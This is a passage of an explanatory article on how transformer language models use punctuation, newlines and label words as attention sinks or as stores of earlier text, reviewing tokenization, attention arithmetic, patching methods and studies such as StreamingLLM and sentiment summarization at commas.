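# Delimiters, punctuation and label words as anchors for information flow in transformers

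## How a transformer passes information between tokens

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a comma or a newline, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Its attention component carries information from one token to another. For each token, the model divides a fixed amount of weight among that token and the ones before it, then mixes their contents in proportion to those weights.

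Much of that weight goes to tokens that seem to carry little meaning. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mapped the attention of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a school arithmetic problem and found that commas and full stops drew more of it than nouns and verbs did. The paper took this as a sign that the model condenses each stretch of text into the punctuation mark that ends it. But *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that in BERT, an older model, full stops and commas receive large weights but contribute little to the output of attention. The disagreement matters in practice because some methods shrink a model's memory by keeping punctuation and discarding words, and because a model's accuracy can change when only the punctuation in a prompt changes.

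### A running example

A few-shot prompt shows a model some worked examples, or demonstrations, before the question. The model picks up the task from them without any retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. This prompt has two labelled reviews and one unlabelled review:

```
Review: The plot is slow and dull.
Sentiment: Negative
Review: A warm, funny film.
Sentiment: Positive
Review: I loved every minute.
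Sentiment:
```

The same content with " | " between the parts reads:

```
Review: The plot is slow and dull. | Sentiment: Negative | Review: A warm, funny film. | Sentiment: Positive | Review: I loved every minute. | Sentiment:
```

The right continuation is "Positive" in both. The delimiters, tokens that mark a boundary, are the five newlines or the five bars, plus the full stops and the comma inside the reviews. The label words are "Negative" and "Positive". The template tokens, the fixed wording around every example, are "Review", "Sentiment" and the colons. This grouping is partly convention, since the newlines also recur in every example and could count as template tokens. The last colon is the target position, where the model predicts the missing label.

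### How delimiters become tokens

A tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model receives it. In most current models, it first splits the text into chunks by a fixed rule and then joins frequent character sequences within each chunk into tokens. No token can extend beyond its chunk, as *TokEval* (2026) notes, so the splitting rule determines whether a full stop and a newline can share a token. The rule that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o allows this because it keeps a run of punctuation in the same chunk as one space before it and any line endings directly after it (*Faster Superword Tokenization*, 2026). *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) describes the same behaviour in the splitter of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

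In the running example, Llama 3 therefore tokenizes the five newlines in two ways. Three follow a full stop and merge with it into a single token, while the other two follow a label word and are separate tokens. In the bar version, the full stop is a separate token, the bar merges with the space before it, and the space after the bar merges with the next word, so "Sentiment" with a leading space replaces "Sentiment" without one. Replacing newlines with bars also changes the tokens for the full stops and field names, so comparing the two formats does not isolate the effect of the delimiter.

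Tokenizers differ in how they handle a newline after punctuation. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the most frequent tokens in one set of model responses under three tokenizers. The newline ranks first in Mistral's list, and no entry there joins it to a full stop. In Llama 3's list, a full stop joined to a newline ranks twelfth and the newline alone ranks fourteenth, and other entries join a full stop or a colon to two newlines. An experiment that searches only for newline tokens can miss these joined tokens. *EchoRL* (2026) divides the reasoning of Qwen2.5 models into steps at tokens 198 and 271, a single and a double newline. But Qwen2.5 encodes a full stop followed by a newline as token 624, which a search for those two numbers misses.

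*Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that changing the delimiter also changes the number of tokens considerably in Qwen2.5 but not at all in LLaMA-2, which gives many symbols a token each. Outsiders have to infer how closed models split text into tokens. *TokEval* uses the token counts that Anthropic's interface returns to approximate Claude's splitter, and its version separates newlines from spaces and tabs.

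### Attention

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes during the computation. Attention heads are units that work in parallel to move information between these vectors. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, and these are also vectors. The match between one token's query and a second token's key determines how much weight the second token's value gets in the information passed to the first.

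For the token at position *i*, the attention weight on the token at position *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors and *d* is the number of entries in each. This function, the softmax, makes all weights positive and makes them add up to 1. A head therefore has no way to attend to nothing. If no earlier token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, which is one proposed reason for attention sinks.

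The sum runs only over positions up to *i* because the causal mask stops a token from attending to anything after it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, implements the mask by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. The newline after "slow and dull." can therefore hold information about that review, but the colon after the first "Review" cannot, because the review has not yet begun. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and nothing in the third review can change how the model represents the two demonstrations.

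What the head passes on to position *i* is the weighted sum

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where *f(x_j)* is the value vector of token *j* after one more learned matrix has transformed it. A token's contribution is thus its weight multiplied by its value vector, and a large weight need not mean a large contribution. Suppose the newline receives a weight of 0.6 and has a transformed value vector of length 0.1, while "dull" receives 0.1 and has a vector of length 3. The newline contributes a vector of length 0.06 and "dull" one of length 0.3, five times as much.

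Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in BERT-base, a model without a causal mask, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Punctuation and BERT's special marker tokens received very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For the marker that closes each paragraph, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69). For commas and full stops the correlation was only −0.25, so shorter vectors offset larger weights much less consistently. Length is an imperfect guide to importance, since a short vector can still matter if later computation is sensitive to its direction.

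### Layers and the key-value cache

A transformer repeats this operation in a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention heads add their output to the vector at every position, and a small network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. The vector at a position therefore holds the cumulative effect of all earlier layers, as *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it. At first, the vector at a newline encodes little more than the fact that the token is a newline, but it can end up holding a good deal of information about the sentence before it.

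Information can therefore travel in several steps. In an early layer, "Negative" may attend to "slow" and "dull" and pick up some information about the review. In a later layer, the last colon may attend to "Negative" and get that information. The last colon could also attend to "dull" directly. The architecture permits both routes, and only experiments can show which one a trained model uses. An anchor is a token through which later tokens get information about earlier text.

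A model generates text one token at a time. The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the states of earlier tokens, so their keys and values stay the same and the model can reuse them. It stores them for every layer in the key-value cache. For each new token, the model computes one new query, compares it with the stored keys and mixes the stored values. The cache grows with every token and can take up a lot of memory in long texts.

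If a method deletes a token from the cache, later tokens can no longer attend to it, but any information it had already passed to other tokens remains in their stored keys and values. A newline could therefore preserve part of a review after the review's words are deleted. Chen and colleagues build on this possibility by keeping only the first few tokens, the delimiters and the most recent text.

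### What the research methods can show

An attention map is a grid of attention weights, for one head or averaged over several. It leaves out the value vectors, so a heavily weighted newline may contribute a lot or almost nothing. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is "by no means a fail-safe indicator" of importance. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate over attention as explanation mostly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Its findings are a reason for caution with transformers, but they don't measure how well attention weights indicate importance there.

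Saliency brings in the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, that is, by the rate at which the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly:

$$I_l = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

Here *A* is the grid of weights for head *h* in layer *l*, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Ranking connections this way takes little computation, but a gradient gives only a first-order approximation of what removing a connection would do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses this limit. The approximation is most reliable for small changes, and removing a weight of 0.6 is not a small change.

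In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on the model's internal states, for instance to tell from the state at a newline whether the preceding review was favourable. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that token, but the model may not use it to make its prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents this problem among other failures.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation and measures the effect on its output. For example, Wang and colleagues set the attention weights from label words to the text before them to zero in the first or last five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. If the output gets worse, the model depends on the removed part, but the result doesn't show which of that part's properties matter, because ablation removes all the information there at once. Removing a delimiter before the softmax also redistributes its attention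 weight among the remaining tokens, which can change the output even if the delimiter stored no information.

Activation patching replaces an internal state instead of removing it. The researcher saves a state from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on a slightly different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example pair. In the running example, the second prompt could have "hated" in place of "loved", and the researcher could patch only the newline after that review. If the predicted label shifts, the newline's state held information about the review's sentiment and the model used it. This test cannot detect information about properties that the two prompts share. Patching between the newline and bar versions is also awkward, because Llama 3 encodes the full stop and newline as one token but the full stop and bar as two, so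 the token positions no longer line up.

Redundancy complicates both kinds of intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Inserting a state from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a state from the altered prompt into the intact one tests whether the original state was necessary. If the last colon can obtain the sentiment from either "loved" or the newline after it alone, patching the newline has an effect in the sufficiency test but not in the necessity test. If the model needs both sources, patching the newline has an effect only in the necessity test.

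Trained models contain backup components that take over when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. If a single ablation of a delimiter has no effect, this is therefore weak evidence that the delimiter stores nothing. Positive results also depend on assumptions, such as that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. *Position* (2026) lists this assumption among others and criticises studies that leave them unstated.

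### Absorbing, storing and marking

A delimiter may do three different things, and much of the dispute about punctuation comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. It may act as an attention sink, which means that many later tokens give it a large attention weight mostly regardless of their own content, even though it may add very little to the output. It may act as an anchor, which stores information from earlier text. Or it may mark a boundary, so that the model treats the text before and after it as separate units. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues internal features whose descriptions fit this last role because they respond to full stops, line breaks and other marks between sentences.

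One token can play more than one of these roles, perhaps in different heads or layers. The attention map in *SepLLM* is not enough to distinguish absorption from storage, because the delimiter receives heavy attention in both cases. Patching is better suited to this. If a newline stores the third review, copying its state into the other prompt should carry over "hated" or "loved". If it only absorbs attention, the copied state should not affect the label. The same is true if it only marks a boundary, because any other newline's state would mark the boundary equally well. Replacing a boundary newline with an ordinary word, however, should stop the model from treating the review and the field name after it as separate parts.

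## Attention sinks: tokens that attract attention whatever they say

To find attention sinks, researchers average the weights that each token receives. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, give the token at position *k* this score in one attention head:

$$\text{sink score}_k = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=k}^{T-1} \alpha_{tk}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and tokens are numbered from 0. A token scores 0.5 if it and all later tokens put, on average, half of their attention on it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar average to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

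A high score alone doesn't show that a token is an attention sink, because a word that is relevant to everything after it could also score highly. A researcher also has to check that the weight stays high when the later text changes. Like an attention map, the score also leaves out the value vectors.

The most common sink is the first token. Many models insert a special beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS, before the text. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 per cent of the attention went to BOS, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

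### The no-operation account

Many heads respond to one specific pattern that is absent at most positions in a text, but their softmax weights still have to add up to 1. Spreading the weights evenly over the earlier words would add an arbitrary mixture of those words to the current token, whereas a head adds almost nothing if it puts most of the weight on a token with a very short value vector. Researchers call this a no-operation, or no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

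Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.8 and the sink's value vector has length 0.1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.08. If the remaining 0.2 goes to a word whose value vector has length 2, the word contributes a vector of length 0.4, five times as much with a quarter of the weight, so the head is still active. At weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the contributions fall to 0.099 and 0.02, and the head is nearly inactive.

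Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that behaves in this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "ve" in "I've", the head puts its weight on the apostrophe. Otherwise it puts the weight on BOS. Of all the tokens in their example sentence, BOS had the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one elsewhere. This is a clear example, but a single head can't show how many of the heads that attend to BOS are idle in the same sense.

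Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that more than half of the attention in some middle layers of BERT went to [SEP], the marker that closes each passage, and that some deeper heads attended heavily to full stops and commas. They also computed gradients and found that, in the layers where attention to [SEP] was high, changing it would barely alter BERT's output, as one would expect if that attention were a no-op. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements in BERT fit this account well for [SEP] but less well for full stops and commas.

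### What happens when the first tokens are evicted

A simple way to limit the key-value cache in a long conversation is to use a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this fails abruptly once the first tokens leave the cache. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity above 5,000 with a plain window of 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

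They called this method StreamingLLM. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the team's own account of the work, describes the output after eviction as "complete gibberish". It reports that the model can process more than 4 million tokens stably when the first four tokens are kept. The model still cannot use text that has left the window.

The no-op account explains the collapse. In the example above, evicting the sink removes its weight of 0.8, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. The word's weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and its contribution from 0.4 to 2, so the head's update becomes five times as large. The same thing happens in hundreds of other heads at once.

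Xiao and colleagues also replaced the first four tokens with newlines. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered. A newline can therefore serve as a sink, but in this experiment it did so because of its position at the start of the text, where a word worked equally well.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked sinks to a few extremely large entries in a token's vector. These massive activations can be 100,000 times larger than typical entries. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues) also describes the sink token's vector as far longer than those of other tokens.

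The location of these entries depends on the model. In Llama-2-13B, Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token. In Llama-2-7B, they also appeared at the first full stop or newline, wherever it was in the text. In Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, they appeared at more delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "of" and "and". In the running example, the Llama-2-7B pattern would make the full stop after "dull" a sink. The newlines after the later reviews would have no massive activations, so any effect they have must have another explanation.

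A token with a long vector can have a very short value because of a normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector to a standard length before the model computes keys and values from it. If two entries are thousands of times larger than the rest, they still dominate after rescaling, and the other entries shrink towards zero. The token's key and value are then nearly the same in any text, and the learned matrices can make the key match most queries and the value very short. Wong and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first and eleventh tokens of an example text had much longer vectors than the other tokens but much shorter keys and values.

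When Sun and colleagues set just four of the large entries to zero in Llama-2-7B, the model's performance collapsed. Setting them to their average over many texts did almost no harm. The model therefore depends on these entries being large but makes little use of how they vary from text to text. So in the layers where a full stop has massive activations, its keys and values can store little about the sentence before it.

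Gu and colleagues trained small models under different conditions to see when sinks appear. Sinks were absent at the start of training and emerged once the model had made real progress on enough data. When they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each attention weight separately and doesn't force the weights to add up to a fixed total, no sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the fixed total helps cause sinks, at least at this scale.

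### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that training favours so many idle heads because they keep tokens distinct from one another. If many attention layers mix the tokens of a long text, their vectors can drift towards a common average and lose the differences that later layers need. In a transformer with only attention layers, the distance from that average shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers also carry each token's earlier vector forward and process it separately, which slows the drift.

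To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final vector of token *j* changes if token *i* changes slightly at the input. They prove an upper limit, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{i \to k_1}\, \bar{\alpha}^{(2)}_{k_1 \to k_2} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{k_{L-1} \to j}$$

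The sum runs over every path information can take from *i* to *j* through the model's *L* layers. Each factor is the attention weight on one step of the path, summed over heads, with an extra term if the information stays at the same token. *C* limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A path with two steps between different tokens, each with a weight of 0.3, contributes 0.09. If a sink takes most of the attention and leaves 0.05 for each step, the path contributes only 0.0025. More layers and longer texts mean more paths, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

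Their most direct test used Gemma 7B. They changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the vectors of the other tokens. It spread much further when they removed BOS, and attention became more even in the heads they plotted. But removing BOS may also create a kind of input that was absent from training, and the change could spread further just because the model is malfunctioning.

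The test of context length avoids this problem because it doesn't remove anything. The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer contexts. All the models reached a similar loss (prediction error in training), so the differences in sinks did not simply reflect how well the models had learned.

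Across 170 prompts, the share of Llama 3.1 heads that gave BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average was 46 per cent in the 8B model (32 layers), 73 per cent in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78 per cent in the 405B model (126 layers). This trend fits the prediction about model size and depth, but it cannot isolate the effect of depth because the larger models also have more heads per layer and longer vectors.

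The final test concerned packing, which joins documents end to end to fill each training sequence. The researchers trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with and without BOS, and let tokens attend either across documents or only within their own. They then counted the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded a threshold, normally 0.3.

| Training set-up | Input in the test | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
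|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS, attention across documents | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first, attention across documents | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first, attention across documents | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No BOS, attention within each document | Text only | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| BOS before each document, attention within each document | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
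| BOS before each document, attention within each document | Text only | 50.2% | 2.68 |

Models without BOS still develop a sink at whichever token comes first. A model that always had BOS in first place relies on that token, and without it loses both the sink and the ability to predict text. This also strengthens the doubt about the Gemma test, since Gemma may depend on BOS in the same way. In the fourth row, confining attention to one document more than halves the share of sinks. The over-mixing account would explain this if most documents were much shorter than the 2,048-token context, because each token would then have fewer others to mix with.

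The over-mixing and no-op accounts are compatible, because over-mixing gives a reason to keep heads idle and the no-op account describes how a head stays idle. However, Barbero and colleagues studied only sinks at the first token, and a full stop in the middle of a paragraph may be different.

### Catch, tag, release

Both accounts treat the sink as empty. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, object that neither explains the sinks that appear later in a text. If a sink only switches heads off, one should be enough, and if it supplies a constant that the architecture lacks, its location should not vary with the text. They propose instead that a later sink marks a group of tokens. In their terms, the sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, and the head copies the sink's value vector to those tokens as a common tag. A deeper layer can then use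 the tag to pick them out.

They illustrate this with a two-layer model whose task is to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 5, 9, [SEP], 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each number *x* starts as the pair (*x*, −1), where the second entry is reserved for the tag, and the separator starts as (0, −*s*), where *s* is a large number such as 100.

In the first layer, the match between two tokens is the product of their first entries plus the product of their second entries. This is 0 + 100 = 100 for 2 and [SEP], and 18 + 1 = 19 for 2 and 9. After the softmax, nearly all the attention weight of both 2 and 4 is on [SEP]. The causal mask stops 5 and 9 from attending to [SEP].

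The value matrix then sets the first entry to zero and reverses the sign of the second, so [SEP] sends (0, 100) to the tokens that attend to it. Adding this to the original pairs gives (2, 99) and (4, 99). The tokens 5 and 9 receive only (0, 1) and become (5, 0) and (9, 0). The separator attends to itself and becomes (0, 0), so it plays no part in the later computation.

In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tokens with a large second entry, 2 and 4, and averages their first entries to get 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output approaches the correct average for any sequence as *s* grows. With these settings the separator is an attention sink by any measure, but its value vector is large and the model cannot do the task without it.

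The evidence from a real model is less complete. In one head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found two sinks that each drew attention from later tokens. When they plotted the head's outputs along the main directions of variation, the tokens fell into groups according to which sink they had attended to. Similar groups were visible in layer 17, so the tags had survived, but the plots don't show whether the model used them there.

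Zhang and colleagues also ran an indirect test by compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its size with three methods. One of them, OATS, keeps the simple large-scale structure in the weight matrices that produces sinks. The other two, Wanda and SparseGPT, are not designed to preserve it, and some sinks disappeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three compressed models scored about the same without worked examples. The gap widened as up to five examples were added, and the SparseGPT version did not improve at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tagging helps the model separate one example from the next. But the three methods also damage a model in many other ways, so the result does not show that losing sinks caused the gap. Changing only the sink's value vector would isolate the effect much better.

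In the revised version, published at NeurIPS 2025, Zhang and colleagues name punctuation as a common example of sinks that depend on the prompt. They also trained probes on the tags and report that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. The separator in the averaging task could not carry such information, because its tag is the same in every sequence. For a tag to reveal whether a statement is true, either the sink's value must vary with the text before it or different tokens must become sinks after true and false statements. If the value varies, the sink passes on information about earlier text and so meets the definition of an anchor. As with any probe, this result does not show whether the model uses the information.

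The revised paper reports that in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, the mechanism extends to more heads and accounts for more of the variation among token vectors. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) observed that attention sinks also persist in three small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It concluded that the tags that open and close these models' reasoning probably serve as structural markers.

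Some recent models use query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard length before comparing them. According to the abstract of *Attention Sinks*, sinks are just as prevalent in these models, even though normalisation limits how high a match can score. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so the constraint behind the no-op account remains, and the finding fits either explanation.

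### Whether both accounts can hold

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier accounts are probably right about the first token, and that "catch, tag, release" describes the sinks that come later.

However, position alone does not separate the two kinds. Wong and colleagues fed mathematical reasoning to models from 11 families and found what they call secondary sinks in several generations of Qwen models. In DeepSeek-14B, for example, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22. The feed-forward network in that layer, which processes each position separately, then turned their vectors towards the BOS vector. From then on, like BOS, they had very long vectors with short keys and values. Secondary sinks tend to be tokens with little meaning of their own, and they last 2 to 22 layers.

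Secondary sinks appear in the middle layers, where the sink score of BOS is lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks compensate for the drop. This offers an answer to the objection that, on the no-op account, one sink should be enough, since the first token may not absorb enough attention in every layer. But their search method favours this answer because it counts a token as a sink only if its vector points in almost the same direction as the BOS vector (a cosine similarity above 0.95). It would miss a sink that carried its own distinct tag.

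There is also evidence that some sinks have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a hallucination detector that passes the highest sink scores from every head to a classifier. The classifier receives no value vectors, yet it relies most on sinks whose value vectors are long. These sinks cannot be no-ops in the sense of the worked case. The finding does not show that they cause hallucinations or that they are delimiters.

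It is unclear why only some models have secondary sinks later in the text. In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio (2025) proposes another account, in which sinks are fixed reference points that let the model compare vectors in a stable coordinate system. Ruscio tracked when attention patterns stop resembling random noise and found that the reference points form very early in training. On this view, the way a model encodes position determines whether it has one central sink or several. Wong and colleagues' results for Qwen fit this view, but CodeLlama and some other model families have similar position settings and no secondary sinks.

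Both accounts can therefore be true of different sinks, and even of different heads attending to the same token. The value vector distinguishes the cases. If it is short, the sink absorbs attention. If it is long but the same in every text, the sink can tag the tokens after it but passes them no information about earlier text. Only a value that changes with the preceding text can make the sink an anchor. The role of punctuation also seems to differ between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on punctuation tokens and found them necessary and sufficient in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

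### Designs that make sinks unnecessary

If sinks exist because the weights must add up to 1, a designer can provide another outlet. One option is a learned sink term, an extra number *b* that each head acquires in training and that appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Here *s* is the match between query and key. The extra term can take any share of the weight, and because it has no value vector, that share contributes zero. If it takes 0.8, the real tokens divide the remaining 0.2 and none of them has to act as a sink. OpenAI used this design in gpt-oss, its open-weight models released in August 2025, and MIT Han Lab lists it as an application of the lab's own idea. Sun and colleagues and Gu and colleagues had also reduced sinks by adding learned constants to the keys or values.

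Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies each entry of a head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes. Gates near 0 suppress the head's output, whichever tokens it attended to. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reported that gating cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent.

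That figure covers only the first token, not full stops and newlines, where the two accounts make different predictions. If delimiters attract attention only because softmax weights must sum to one, a gate or a learned sink term should remove most of their attention too. If they tag the text that follows or store information about the text before them, later tokens should still attend to them, because neither a gate nor a sink term replaces that information. A good test would be to measure the attention on delimiters in two models that differ only in the gate. This would also show whether attention maps from models without a gate, such as the Llama-3-8B-Instruct map in *SepLLM*, make punctuation look more important than it is.

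## Punctuation and newlines as stores of the preceding text

Some researchers think that models store information about a clause in the state at the punctuation mark that closes it, and that later tokens get at least some of this information from the mark instead of from the clause's words. The mark is an anchor only if a later token uses what it stores. In the running example, the full stop after "slow and dull" would hold something like "unfavourable", and the last colon would pick this up by attending to the full stop.

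The causal mask hides later text from each token, so closing marks are a convenient place to store information about the text before them. The state at "dull" can draw on the whole review, but it also has to represent the word "dull", and nothing yet shows that the review is over, since it might continue "but beautifully shot". The full stop is the first position where both the whole clause and the fact that it has ended are available. The full stop also has little meaning of its own, which may leave more room in its vector for other information.

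The same property helps researchers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a model's states for pairs of sentences that differ only in their last word. If a full stop follows that word, the last token is the same in both sentences, so any difference between its two states must come from the earlier text. Without the full stop, the comparison also picks up the difference between the two words. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran into this problem with LLaMA-2 models. When they used the states at the last word instead of the full stop, statements sometimes grouped by that word, such as "China", whether or not they were true.

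Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses such states. Their prompt gave two statements about cities with the verdicts TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran LLaMA-2-13B on a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and patched the states from that run into the original run one position and one layer at a time. The answer shifted towards TRUE when they patched the city name, the statement's last word or full stop, or the end of the prompt. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both versions, so their states must have received information from the city name. The full stop was therefore not the only store. According to a footnote, this behaviour is more context-dependent in the largest LLaMA model.

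### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, call this gathering of information the "summarization motif". They first looked for a sentiment direction, a line through the space of the model's vectors running from unfavourable towards favourable text. Five methods, each applied to adjectives in short artificial film reviews, found similar directions in GPT2-small.

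They then traced how GPT2-small completes prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads copy sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie". Later heads read sentiment both from that copy and directly from the two original words. Since "movie" is a noun, this kind of storage is not limited to punctuation.

Commas played a larger part in a harder task. Each prompt described one person who loves parties and another who hates them, said both were invited to a gala, and ended with a phrase such as "John feels very", which the model had to complete with "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this, and several of its heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's preference. The pattern remained when Tigges and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by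 the lengths of the value vectors, following Kobayashi and colleagues, so these commas were not merely absorbing attention.

To compare the commas with the words, they replaced the value vectors for a phrase such as "John hates parties," with those for "John loves parties,". They kept all the attention weights fixed so that the model could not respond by attending elsewhere. They then measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. Replacing the words and commas together reduced this gap by 75 per cent, replacing only the words reduced it by 38 per cent, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent. The commas therefore supplied about as much of the information as all the words before them. The two separate effects add up to the joint effect, as expected if the model has two parallel routes.

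Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference, then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose with the length of the inserted text, from 0.29 with none to 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. They suggest that summaries may become more important in longer contexts. However, the ratio would also rise if the phrases mattered less and the full stops mattered no more than before, and 22 tokens is short compared with the contexts that current models handle.

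The artificial prompts put a mark exactly where a summary would be useful. For a test on natural text, the researchers used sentences from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept the reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent, and then removed information from the model's states:

| What the researchers removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Fall in logit difference |
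|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 38 | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 18 | 18% |
| Everything specific to each comma | 19 | 17% |
| Random directions, at every token | under 1 | under 1% |

In the third case, they replaced each comma's state with the average state of all commas in the dataset. This did hardly more damage than removing the sentiment direction alone, so most of what the model used at commas in this task was sentiment. Tigges and colleagues emphasise accuracy, and on that measure commas account for nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect. Measured by logit difference, commas account for about a quarter. The comparison with random directions shows that the choice of direction matters. Testing whether the choice of token also matters would require removing the sentiment direction at an equal number of other neutral words, such as "the".

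### A planned rhyme at the newline

A closing mark might also hold information the model has computed about the text to come. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used a separately trained network to break the model's states into components, and found components for possible rhyme words at the newline before the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" component, the model ended on "habit" much more often and also changed the preceding words, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a component for "green", the model could end on "green", although it does not rhyme.

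Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a technique called steering to move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain". They averaged the model's states at one position over 85 lines of each kind, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the state at the same position in a new line.

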